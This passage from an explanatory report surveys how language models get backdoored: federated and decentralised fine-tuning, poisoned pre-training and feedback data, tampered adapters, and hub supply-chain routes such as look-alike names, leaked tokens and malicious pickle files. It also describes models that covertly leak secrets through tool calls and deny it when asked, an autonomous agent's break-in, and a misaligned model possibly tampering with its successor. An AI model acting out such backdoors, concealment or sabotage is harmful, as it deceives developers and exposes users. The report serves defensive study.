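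Krum and another rule, FreqFed, kept the attack's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data, but they lowered ordinary accuracy by 1% to 2%. A third defence did little. All three failed once most participants had poisoned data. Because two of the three worked while clean participants were in the majority, Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat. Their results do show that a rule built to find a few odd updates can't help when most updates are poisoned.

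#### Dishonest servers and networks without one

The operator of the server can also be the attacker. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a server that uses the participants' updates to reconstruct text resembling their private data, then trains an advertising backdoor into the shared question-answering model. The participants see only the finished model, which answers ordinary questions about as well as before. A little further training on the participants' own clean data gradually suppressed the backdoor.

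In some groups, members exchange adapters directly with their neighbours in a network instead of using a server. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues showed in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) that a single dishonest member could pass a backdoor to neighbours who had never trained on a poisoned example. The neighbours' models then refused 48% to 63% of the prompts that contained the trigger. When each member first compared each incoming adapter's behaviour with that of its own adapter and rejected suspicious ones, the refusal rate on these prompts fell to 2.2% or less. Each member could examine every contribution separately before combining it with the others, which a server using secure aggregation cannot do.

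All of these attacks took place in experiments, and it isn't clear how many real systems they threaten. *FedGraph* (2026) still describes backdoors in the federated fine-tuning of language models as underexplored. *Hail to the Thief* (2025), which studies attacks on decentralised reinforcement learning, mentions only a few test deployments and identifies no such system in active use that pays its participants.

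### Adapters and merged models from third parties

The software firm in the dental example added a stranger's adapter to its model without ever joining a federated network. An attacker using this method needs an account on a model hub and a reason for people to download the file, but no access to the firm. The firm sees a small file of numbers and a description of what the adapter does. If it runs a few tests, it also sees that the letters are friendlier.

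A backdoored adapter works only with the base model it was made for, or very similar ones, so the attacker has to guess which model victims will use. If a firm stores the adapter separately, it can remove the backdoor by deleting the file. Once the firm has merged the adapter into the main weights, it can no longer do this unless it kept the original weights.

Merging models carries a similar risk. The simplest merge averages the models' weights, as federated learning does, but with far fewer participants. A tampered model makes up half of a two-way average, compared with a hundredth of the federated average above, so it can have a large effect without an oversized update. The merged model also usually receives no later stream of honest updates to wear the backdoor away.

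In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how malicious models affect systems that combine models from different parties. These systems merge the models, let them debate or route each question to one of them. The researchers built four types of malicious model and tested the combined systems on ten datasets. On average, performance fell by 7.12% on reasoning and 7.94% on safety. Outside supervisors that excluded suspect models recovered about 95% of the original performance.

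These figures measure general damage, which an owner could notice by comparing scores before and after adding a model. They are a poor guide to how often a backdoor would go undetected, because a model that behaves well until its trigger appears gives a supervisor no reason to exclude it.

### Poisoned pre-training data

Developers of large language models collect much of their pre-training data from the public web, where anyone can post text. To tamper with this data, an attacker doesn't need to contact the developer or know how the model works. Vassilev and colleagues describe one route in which a dataset's publisher distributes a list of web addresses rather than the content. Some of the domains later expire, and an attacker can buy them and change what the next person downloads.

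For years, the main argument that poisoned training data wouldn't matter for large models was that the rest of their data would dilute it. Researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments), so the attacker would need to control 260 million of them, and still more for a larger model.

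#### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of training data per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random places and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

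The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after reading the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team measured the effect with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this had no visible protective effect. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Poisoning 0.1% of that data would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

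In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. In one, they taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1, an open-weight chat model, so that it would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

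So dilution is a poor defence, at least for simple backdoors and models up to this size. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their result leaves several steps of a real attack untested. They put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, bypassing any filter that might have removed them. They did not check whether the pre-training backdoor would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that turn a base model into a product. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. They also did not examine whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents.

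Banerjee and Aarne go further than the evidence when they take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models "of any size", since the largest model tested had 13 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is more careful, and notes that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data and that the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could implant a complex data-stealing routine in a frontier model.

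#### Does it survive, and can it make an agent act?

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up two of the open questions. They trained three models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands, using clean data for fine-tuning and two further rounds of training. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker.

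The team compared a rare trigger, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent will read it, with one that could occur naturally on the target's own machines. After all the clean training, the success rates were as follows:

| Weights in the model | Naturally occurring trigger | Rare, planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

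For these figures, Hu and colleagues let the agent try each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the malicious command appeared at least once. If the attempts were independent and each had an 8% chance of producing the command, the score would be about 93%. A score of 90% therefore does not mean that the agent obeyed the trigger in 90% of attempts, though the measure makes sense for a service that receives the same trigger repeatedly.

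The developer would have had little reason to suspect poisoning. After pre-training, the poisoned four-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the malicious command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts.

The 0.1% share of poison in these models came to about 500,000 documents, compared with 250 in Souly's. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500, using the rare trigger and the largest model, the success rate fell to 1.4%. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents did slightly worse, at 0.8%, which the team attributes to chance. Ten times as many documents as Souly used had only a faint effect. The number needed evidently depends on what the attacker wants the model to do and how much later training the backdoor has to survive. It also depends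 on how the attacker writes the documents, since another design the team tried, with the same natural trigger and the same share of poison, reached only 3.2% in the largest model.

#### Getting the text into the training data

Both of these studies started from poisoned text that was already in the dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely planted text is to get that far. They looked at comments under web pages, since a stranger can add these to a site that somebody else runs. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in several well-known training datasets, and multiplied three estimates:

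- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section that they could detect
- 71.9% of the comments remained after a program had converted the page to plain text
- 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters for language and quality

The product is about 0.13%. At roughly that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which Graf and colleagues consider possible with automated commenting. Hu's 500,000 documents would require about 385 million pages. Text in advertisements did not get through, because the archive saves pages before the advertisements load.

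The estimate has a wide margin of error. Graf and colleagues inserted their text into archived copies instead of posting it on real sites, so they did not measure how many sites would have blocked or deleted the comments. They also used the filters of one openly documented dataset, and large AI companies may filter their data differently.

They then tried to make models of up to 1.3 billion weights prefer one company to a competitor. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the base models shifted towards the favoured company by about 19 to 21 percentage points. After clean fine-tuning, the shift was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Larger models therefore retained less of the shift, whereas in Hu's experiments they retained more of the poisoning's effect.

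The two teams' results probably disagree because they implanted different things. Graf's team implanted a general preference for a company, which can show up in any conversation, so ordinary fine-tuning may correct it. Hu's backdoor responded only to a specific cue that the clean data never contained. Graf's models were also mostly smaller. Whatever the reason, the two results together show that bigger models are not always easier to poison.

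### Fine-tuning data and human feedback

Developers obtain most of their fine-tuning data privately, so an attacker usually has to work inside the company or contribute to the data, for example as a contractor who writes example answers. Souly's result for fine-tuning suggests that such a person would not need to contribute a large share of the data. But Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practical side of this attack less than the poisoning of web text.

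Banerjee and Aarne expect attacks at this stage to succeed more often than attacks through the web, because an insider can study the filters first and, they think, developers probably check private data less strictly than public data. The simplest poisoned examples, though, contain the trigger in plain text, where a reviewer could find it. But in Phantom Transfer, an experiment they cite, a language model reviewing the data did not filter out the poisoned examples, even though it had exact information about how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for.

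Attackers can also tamper with human feedback. Developers ask people to compare or rate a model's answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the answers of the main model, which is trained to score highly. If some raters consistently reward harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears, the reward model can learn to do the same, and the main model learns to produce those answers. This kind of attack can create the phrase that Vassilev and colleagues give as an example of poisoning, which switches off a model's restrictions.

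In this attack, the developer sees ratings that mostly look normal and a reward model that predicts them well. The developer would find the problem only by examining ratings for the phrase in question or by comparing raters with one another. The attack also has to work on the reward model and then on the main model, and honest ratings of similar answers counteract it.

Banerjee and Aarne describe how members of the public could manipulate a chatbot through user ratings. They could provoke it into politically slanted answers and then click "thumbs up", so that a developer who trains on such clicks would gradually shift the model toward that slant. The attack needs no inside access, but it does need enough coordinated accounts to outweigh everyone else who clicks. A constant bias like this would also be easier to notice than a backdoor.

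### Did planted text backdoor DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne give the poisoning of a widely used model as their example of attacks on AI integrity "already happening in the wild". By their account, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the repositories to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass R1's safeguards.

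If true, this would be the most important case in this area, because one person without special access would have backdoored one of the world's best-known models. But Banerjee and Aarne offer little evidence. They cite *Poison in the Pipeline*, a post that Pliny himself wrote with Figueroa, and add no test or measurement of their own.

To establish the claim, someone would have to show that the text was in R1's training data and that it caused the behaviour. DeepSeek has published R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can't check whether the data includes the text. Showing that R1 drops its safeguards when it reads Pliny's text would not be enough, because many jailbreaks work on models that were not trained on them. R1 might also have learned the text from other pages where people discussed it, which would make the poisoning an accident. If a chatbot can search the web, it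 may read the text while answering, in which case the attack is prompt injection and the weights are unchanged.

A controlled experiment could separate these explanations by comparing two models that differ only in whether the planted text was in their training data. Souly and Hu did this with their own models, and their results make Pliny's account plausible but don't confirm it. For now, the DeepSeek case is a claim by the person who says he carried out the attack.

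### Systems that learn from their users

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning attacks difficult in practice because an attacker needs some control over training. The real cases they list all involve systems that kept training on new material after release, so users had this control without breaking in.

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and within 24 hours users had corrupted it so badly that Microsoft took it offline. At about the same time, spammers tried to retrain Gmail's spam filter by sending it millions of e-mails, hoping it would then let other malicious messages through. In another incident, somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform. The aim was to make VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, misclassify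 that family.

Tay is an awkward example of model hijacking because a crowd changed it, rather than one attacker with a plan, and the bad behaviour needed no trigger. Everyone could see the behaviour, so it ended within a day. The spam senders and the VirusTotal attackers wanted something closer to hijacking, a filter that lets their own material pass but keeps working for everyone else. But both of those systems classify content rather than generate it.

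The incidents show how little access an attacker needs when the owner trains the model on whatever data it receives. The owner can limit the damage by restoring an earlier copy of the model, if it kept one and knows when the poisoning began. The timing is easy to identify when a chatbot starts insulting people in public, but an owner might not discover a hidden backdoor until long after the last clean copy has become useless.

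### Insiders and stolen credentials

An employee who works on training, or a stranger who has stolen that employee's login, can reach the data, the training program and the weights. Vassilev and colleagues add that defence remains difficult when an attacker may control the training program's source code or settings, partly because training involves randomness. Two runs of the same program can produce different weights even if nobody has tampered with either, so a difference does not prove tampering.

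Banerjee and Aarne rate foreign states as the most likely to do this to a leading American developer, because states have money, skilled teams and a record of sabotaging other technology, though they risk sanctions or retaliation if caught. Insiders are rated moderately likely. They may be recruits of a foreign intelligence service, people with strong political views or employees with a grievance, and the threat of prosecution deters some of them. Among insiders, Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security rules and explain unusual access as company business, and junior engineers, who handle training data and weights every day.

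Banerjee and Aarne also count terrorist groups among the possible attackers, expecting them to try cruder attacks on public data, along with AI agents that have goals of their own. AI companies already use models to write code and want them to automate AI research, so a misaligned model could have a chance to tamper with its successor's training. Banerjee and Aarne thought that such tampering, like a sophisticated secret loyalty, was probably beyond the models of the time. They leave out ordinary criminals because ransomware and data theft pay better. That judgement may hold for frontier models, but it is less convincing for a small firm's product, where an attacker might make some money with much less effort by steering customers to one insurer.

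Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned training data first among the methods available to these attackers. Poisoning web text requires no break-in, and experiments have shown that it can implant simple backdoors. They concede that this is "spray and pray", since the attacker can't control whether the text survives filtering, ends up in the training run or has the intended effect. Poisoning the private datasets used later in training requires inside access but gives the attacker much more control.

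They rank direct changes to the weights lower because they expect developers to notice them. If someone sets weights to zero, the zeros remain visible in the file. If someone adds random noise, the model's error jumps, and developers who save copies throughout training can compare the error with earlier records. This argument works for sabotage, where the attacker only wants to make the model worse, but it is much weaker for a backdoor, because an attacker would implant one through careful training that leaves the average error almost unchanged.

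Banerjee and Aarne recognise part of this problem, the model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned copy elsewhere and exchanges it for the real weights. Performance tests might not reveal the swap, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record a digital fingerprint of the weights at every stage and check it at the next.

Their fictional opening scenario, set in 2028, combines several of these methods. Chinese operatives trick engineers at an American AI company into giving up their logins, learn how the company filters its data, and then flood public code repositories with poisoned text that will pass the filters. The company's next programming agent inserts subtle flaws into American software, and no one finds out for nine months. The scenario shows how a break-in could remove the main uncertainty of poisoning from outside, which is whether the poisoned text will get through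 the filters. Because the operatives never touch the weights, a fingerprint of the finished model would match the company's records.

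## Tampered pre-trained models passed off as genuine

An attacker who can't influence a developer's training can download a finished open-weight model, change its weights and publish the result as the original. The attacker controls exactly what goes into the file, whereas text planted on the web may be filtered out before training. The attack still depends on a developer choosing the altered copy and using it.

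### From publication to use

An attacker needs only an account on a model hub to publish a tampered copy. The copy won't stand out just because it differs from the original, since hubs are full of legitimate modified versions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, an analysis of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, maps the family trees that form as people fine-tune, adapt and compress one another's models.

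Suppose an engineer at the dental software firm is looking for a chat model. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* describes the usual steps. She chooses a hub and a model, installs the hub's software library and loads the model with a few lines of code. Then she checks that it fits her system, fine-tunes it, tests it, saves a copy and deploys it. She makes most of her decisions about trust when she chooses the model, based on its page.

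A model's page shows a two-part name, made up of the account and the model. A user may take the account name as evidence of who made the model. That works only if the user reads it correctly, the account still belongs to the same people, and nobody else has their login.

She also sees the model's download and like counts. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes how an account called Open-OSS copied the page of Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI release, almost word for word. In under 18 hours the copy was first on the hub's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the model had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. The harm came from a malicious script that accompanied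 the model, but the numbers would have been just as misleading if the weights had been altered instead.

Even accurate download counts are weak evidence that a model is genuine, because they show only that other people chose the same model. According to *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face Deep Learning Model Registry* (2023), the ninth most downloaded model on the hub had 6.9 million downloads a month but no model card, the page where developers describe a model.

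The engineer may then compare benchmark scores, but an attacker can copy the original's scores along with the rest of its page. If she runs the benchmarks herself, a model with a well-made backdoor will still pass. Her compatibility check doesn't help either, because it shows whether the model's inputs and outputs suit her software, and a tampered copy suits it as well as the original does.

Some developers never visit the hub and instead choose from the catalogue of a cloud company, which gets many of its models from Hugging Face. According to Unit 42, a green check mark beside a model's name in Google's Vertex AI means that Google has verified that the model can run on the platform. A customer could easily think it means that Google has checked the model for tampering. The dental practice that buys the finished product doesn't see the hub's page, and relies on a judgement that one engineer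 made from a name and a few numbers.

### Look-alike accounts

The easiest way for an attacker to exploit a trusted name is to register a similar one. While scanning more than 500,000 models on Hugging Face, the security company Protect AI found accounts posing as Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Ericsson and other well-known companies. Several of these accounts hosted malicious code.

Hugging Face lets an organisation verify its identity by showing that it controls a web domain, and then displays a badge. Protect AI points out that a visitor can easily overlook a missing badge, and that a developer who downloads a model through code can't tell whether it came from a verified organisation. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* found in 2023 that few organisations had gone through verification. Most honest organisations therefore had no badge either, which made a missing badge a poor warning.

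The hub mostly deals with look-alikes after someone reports them. It removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it, but the copy had already topped the trending list.

### Abandoned names

An attacker can also obtain the exact name of a trusted account. When an organisation renames its account or transfers its models to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one so that existing software keeps working. But if a stranger registers the old name, the redirect fails, and software that still requests the old name receives the stranger's model.

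Legit Security demonstrated this in 2023. Its researchers used archived copies of the hub's pages to collect old names and found tens of accounts that a stranger could take over in this way. They suspected there were many more, since the archive was incomplete. They took over the former name of the ai-forever account, whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total.

Hugging Face replied that it already had a mechanism for retiring popular names. The mechanism had missed this one, so the company added the name to a blocklist by hand. According to The Information, Hugging Face retired the names of its most popular models automatically and had to handle the rest manually, which Liav Caspi of Legit Security doubted would work at scale. The researchers never learned whether the automatic mechanism had changed.

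Two years later, Unit 42 found the problem in larger systems. It distinguished accounts deleted without a transfer of their models from those deleted after one. Without a transfer, software that loads the model stops working, which alerts the developer. After a transfer, the redirect keeps the software running without interruption, even when the attacker's model replaces the real one.

Unit 42 searched the catalogues of Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry for models whose original accounts no longer existed. On each platform, it registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded its own model and gained access to the machine that ran it. It also found thousands of open-source projects containing names that anyone could claim, and several such models on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists.

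The uploaded models contained code that opened a connection to Unit 42's servers. Unit 42 did not test altered weights, but the platforms fetched whatever was stored under the name, so a model with a backdoor in its weights would have reached them the same way.

After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began daily scans for models whose owners had disappeared and stopped customers from deploying them. Unit 42 described no comparable change at Microsoft or Hugging Face and wrote that the risk "still exists". A developer can avoid the risk by requesting an exact version of a model instead of whatever currently has its name.

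### Exposed credentials

An attacker with a stolen login doesn't need to imitate anyone. Programs usually log in to Hugging Face with a token, a string of characters that works like a password. Developers sometimes leave tokens in code they publish.

*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes a search of GitHub and Hugging Face by the security company Lasso Security. The search found 1,681 working tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Of these tokens, 655 had write permission, but only 77 of those allowed changes to organisations' accounts, including their models.

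Those 77 included the accounts of Meta, BigScience and EleutherAI. Lanyado's team had full access to their models Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, which many others build on. The team could also have changed 14 datasets, some with hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. To prove its access without harming anyone, the team created an empty model page called "test" inside Meta's account. An attacker with the same access could have replaced a model while keeping its real name, page and download count. None of the dental firm engineer's checks would have detected the change.

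Many of the affected organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked their tokens the day they learned of the exposure. Hugging Face had officially retired an older type of organisation-wide token, but these tokens could still read private models until the company closed the gap. At the time, Lanyado complained that Hugging Face did not search for exposed tokens and revoke them, as GitHub did.

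Hugging Face announced changes of this kind in 2024, after someone gained access to secrets stored in Spaces, its service for running small applications. SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying it had removed organisation tokens and improved its ability to find and invalidate leaked tokens. In June 2026, Hugging Face (2026) began to let automated systems publish models without a stored token, so developers have less to leak.

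But developers still leave credentials in public places. SC Media's *Study: AI firms prevalently expose verified secrets* reports that the security company Wiz found leaked credentials on GitHub from 65% of 50 leading AI firms. One Hugging Face token exposed nearly 1,000 private models. In 2026, Truffle Security scanned public data on Hugging Face, with Hugging Face's help, and found working credentials for many services. Some of these would have let a stranger change widely installed software.

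Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in that July, when an autonomous AI agent reached internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later revealed its own models were involved. Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It said it had verified that its own software packages were clean and had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models. Finding no evidence of tampering is a weaker assurance than verifying that the models are clean, though nothing published suggests that the intruder changed any weights.

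### A conversion service that could change other people's models

Hugging Face also runs a service that converts models from an older file format, which can carry executable code, to one that stores only the weights. Anyone could ask it to convert any public model. The service's bot then proposed the new file to the model's owner, who could accept or reject it.

In 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that an attacker could take over Hugging Face's model conversion service by submitting a malicious model. The attacker could then have altered other models during conversion, or used the service's bot account to propose changes to any model on the hub. Owners had good reason to accept these proposals, since they came from an official account and offered better security. HiddenLayer tested the attack partly on its own copies of the system and stopped short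 of taking the bot's credentials.

The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then. Google and Microsoft, which had 905 models on the hub between them, had both accepted some of its changes. HiddenLayer found that, among each company's ten most downloaded models, those with accepted changes had a combined 16.3 million downloads in a month. An attack could have reached users through these downloads, but HiddenLayer did not report that any model had been altered. It warned Hugging Face before publishing so that the company could close the service or add safeguards, but did not report what the company did.

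An owner worried about an accepted change could have checked it. Converting a file to another format should leave every weight unchanged, so a program can compare the weights in the two files and flag any difference.

### Compressed copies made by third parties

That comparison doesn't work for compressed copies. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, too much for many ordinary computers. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, called quantization, reduces this to about 4 gigabytes with some loss of quality. Volunteers often make such copies soon after a release, and many people download these instead of the original.

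Compressing a model by rounding its weights changes almost all of them, so a compressed copy never matches the original, even if its maker is honest. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) argues that someone could explain a malicious change as a rounding error. A developer could compress the original herself and compare the results, but she would need to know exactly how the maker compressed it, and she probably downloaded the smaller copy to avoid handling the original.

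This route has less published evidence than the others. HiddenLayer connected the false Privacy Filter to a second account with six model pages, five of them labelled GGUF, a file format popular for compressed models. Whoever made the pages was evidently targeting people looking for compressed copies, but the danger was again in a script. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* offers only an argument about this route and does not test a compressed copy.

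In May 2026, Hugging Face added a filter that hides fine-tuned models, adapters, merged models and compressed copies from search results. The filter makes original models easier to find, but it is of little use to people whose computers can't run the originals.

### PoisonGPT and BadSeek

Demonstrations of models with altered weights began soon after chat models became popular. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin described a 2023 experiment on GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. They used a published method for editing individual facts to make the model name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h".

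To show that testing would not reveal the change, Huynh and Hardouin ran both versions on the ToxiGen benchmark. The two versions differed in accuracy by 0.1%, so a hub that accepted the original on that basis would also have accepted the copy. But ToxiGen tests how a model handles toxic language, not what it knows about the moon. The result shows that the edit did not damage the model in general, but leaves open how the copy would have done on a history test. Huynh and Hardouin also claimed that other facts stayed the same, but gave no measurements to support this.

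Anyone who asked the model about the moon landing would get the wrong answer. The edited fact needed no secret trigger, so it was not a backdoor in the usual sense. It was hard to find only because a model can answer questions about millions of facts and a tester has no reason to try that one.

The experiment showed very little about whether people would fall for the name. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports just over 40 downloads, which Huynh thought came from people who knew about the backdoor and wanted to study it. He considered it "highly unlikely" that anyone had left out the letter by accident. The page also carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but it did not disclose that the model contained a falsehood. Huynh and Hardouin's company, Mithril Security, was about to launch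 a product for proving where models come from, so it had a commercial reason to emphasize the danger. Hugging Face agreed that provenance was a key issue, but called the company's framing an advertisement.

BadSeek, the subject of *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, is closer to a modern attack. A programmer made it over a weekend by training only a small part of an open-weight coding model with seven billion weights. It behaved as if a hidden instruction had been added to every user request. It inserted malicious code into web pages it wrote, and when it screened e-mails for fraud, it marked messages from one particular sender as safe, whatever they contained.

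The first behaviour could do damage before anyone reviewed the code, since programmers often run a program on their own machines to try it out. The second would let an attacker get past a company's defences without otherwise changing how the filter worked. The essay describes BadSeek as "nearly identical" to the original model, but includes no benchmark scores for either version, no success rate, and no test of whether the change would survive further fine-tuning. It is good evidence that one person can build such a model cheaply, but weaker evidence about how well the model would stay hidden.

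### Models that use tools

A backdoored chat model can do harm only if people use what it writes. If the dental model drafts a misleading letter, a receptionist may still stop it from being sent. An agent's output, however, can go directly to a program that acts on it.

Altered weights can't open a file or send a message by themselves. The surrounding software gives the model a list of available tools, such as a calendar or a way to run commands. The model replies with a request that names a tool and the details to give it. The request is only text and has no effect until the software acts on it. The software carries it out, refuses it or refers it to a person, then returns the result to the model.

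Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, altered an open-weight model with eight billion parameters so that it made one hidden request when it detected a tool for running commands. The request would send a secret from the model's working environment to an outsider. The model then answered the user normally without mentioning the request. It behaved like any other assistant in plain chat, so a developer who tested it there before adding tools would have found nothing wrong.

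The team also tested whether instructions could stop the hidden action. In 20 trials they told the model not to perform it, and the model performed it every time. In ten more they asked directly about the behaviour, and the model never disclosed it. With so few trials, the true rates are uncertain. The ten denials, for example, are compatible with a model that would disclose the behaviour about a quarter of the time. Even so, there is little reason to rely on instructions as a defence when they failed in all 20 trials.

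Haryati and Zychlinski's analysis points to other ways of stopping the attack, although they call such instructions "the only off-switch a victim has". The attack requires software that carries out the first request without confirmation, a secret within the model's reach and a path from the working environment to the outside, so it fails if the developer removes any one of these. A careful tester could also reproduce the condition that activates the behaviour. A rare phrase might never come up in a million test prompts, but this model misbehaved as soon as it had the tool. A developer who gave it that tool, a worthless secret and a monitored connection would probably catch it at the first attempt.

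Other attacks on agents activate only under a more specific condition. Haryati and Zychlinski describe SilentCall, a 2026 experiment in which models began to leak credentials only after a certain date. The models leaked them on at least 99.6% of requests that met the condition, and their visible answers showed no sign of it. The team also found that software monitoring an agent's requests could detect the attack. In an experiment by the security company ProjectDiscovery, a model altered with less than $50 of training made a coding agent steal secrets every time the trigger appeared and never without it.

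Changing the weights is cheap enough that money no longer limits who can attempt this attack. The attacker's main difficulty is getting someone to run the tampered model with tools and few restrictions.

### How close these demonstrations come to a real attack

Each experiment covers a different part of the path from an altered file to a harmed user:

| Demonstration | Altered weights? | Where it ran | People outside the team who used it |
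|---|---|---|---|
| Huynh and Hardouin's PoisonGPT | Yes | Hugging Face | Just over 40 downloads, probably by researchers |
| Unit 42's abandoned names | No, added code | Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry | None reported |
| BadSeek | Yes | Public demonstration page and Hugging Face | Visitors who knew it had a backdoor |
| Haryati and Zychlinski's agent | Yes | The team's own laboratory | None reported |

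None of them got an altered model into the product of a developer who believed it was genuine. The separate parts fit together well enough that a capable attacker could probably do it. But we don't know how often it would succeed, because nobody has measured how many developers would choose the false copy, or how many would then use it in a way that triggered the hidden behaviour.

It is also unclear who would want to plant a backdoor in a model's weights. Whoever was behind the false Privacy Filter had a page at the top of the trending list and used it to distribute an ordinary program that steals passwords. Such a program works as soon as the victim runs it, while a backdoor is useful only after someone has built a product on the model, and it may lose much of its effect when they fine-tune it. Stealing passwords is therefore the better plan for a criminal who wants money quickly. A backdoor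 would suit someone more patient, such as a government that wants flawed code in a rival's systems. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a hypothetical operation of that sort but gives no evidence that one has taken place.

The lack of known victims is only slightly reassuring. Hugging Face disabled PoisonGPT after Huynh and Hardouin publicly announced that it was malicious, and an attacker would not announce that.

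## Malicious model files and chat templates found on public hubs

Security researchers keep finding models on public hubs that attackers uploaded to harm the people who download them. In the cases researchers reported in 2026, the attackers relied on the files that come with a model's weights rather than on altered weights. These files can run code on the user's computer or change the text the model reads before it answers.

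### What comes with the weights

When the engineer at the dental software firm downloads a chat model, she gets a folder of files. The largest files contain the weights. A settings file describes the network's design, such as its number of layers, so that her software can rebuild it. Some models also include their own Python code, usually because the standard software doesn't support their design yet. A chat template, a small program, turns each conversation into the text the model reads.

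Even the weights file can be dangerous. Many older models use pickle, a general format for saving data in Python. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, a pickle file can make Python run code while it loads the model. The security company ReversingLabs found two models on the hub that used this to open a reverse shell, a connection through which a stranger can type commands on the victim's machine. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a similar file from March 2026 that posed as Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but contained no real weights. It had 108 downloads in three days, and each of the hub's scanners had either reported no issue or not finished checking.

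The settings file can also direct the loading software to Python files in the same download, which then run with the user's permissions. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, call this a critical security concern on hubs such as Hugging Face, ModelScope and OpenCSG. The software normally runs these files only with the user's permission, but some legitimate models won't load without it, so users get used to granting it.

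SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) reports a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for loading models. The company Pluto Security disclosed the flaw in June 2026. An attacker could put code in a model's settings file, and an ordinary loading command would run it even if the user had refused remote code. Organisations that followed Hugging Face's security advice were therefore also exposed.

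Safer file formats prevent a model file from running code when it is loaded. Safetensors, the format that Hugging Face's conversion service produces, stores only the weights and a description of their arrangement. This protects the computer that loads the file, but not the people affected by a model whose weights have been altered. If someone saved BadSeek, the coding model with a backdoor, as a safetensors file, the altered weights would load correctly and the backdoor would still work.

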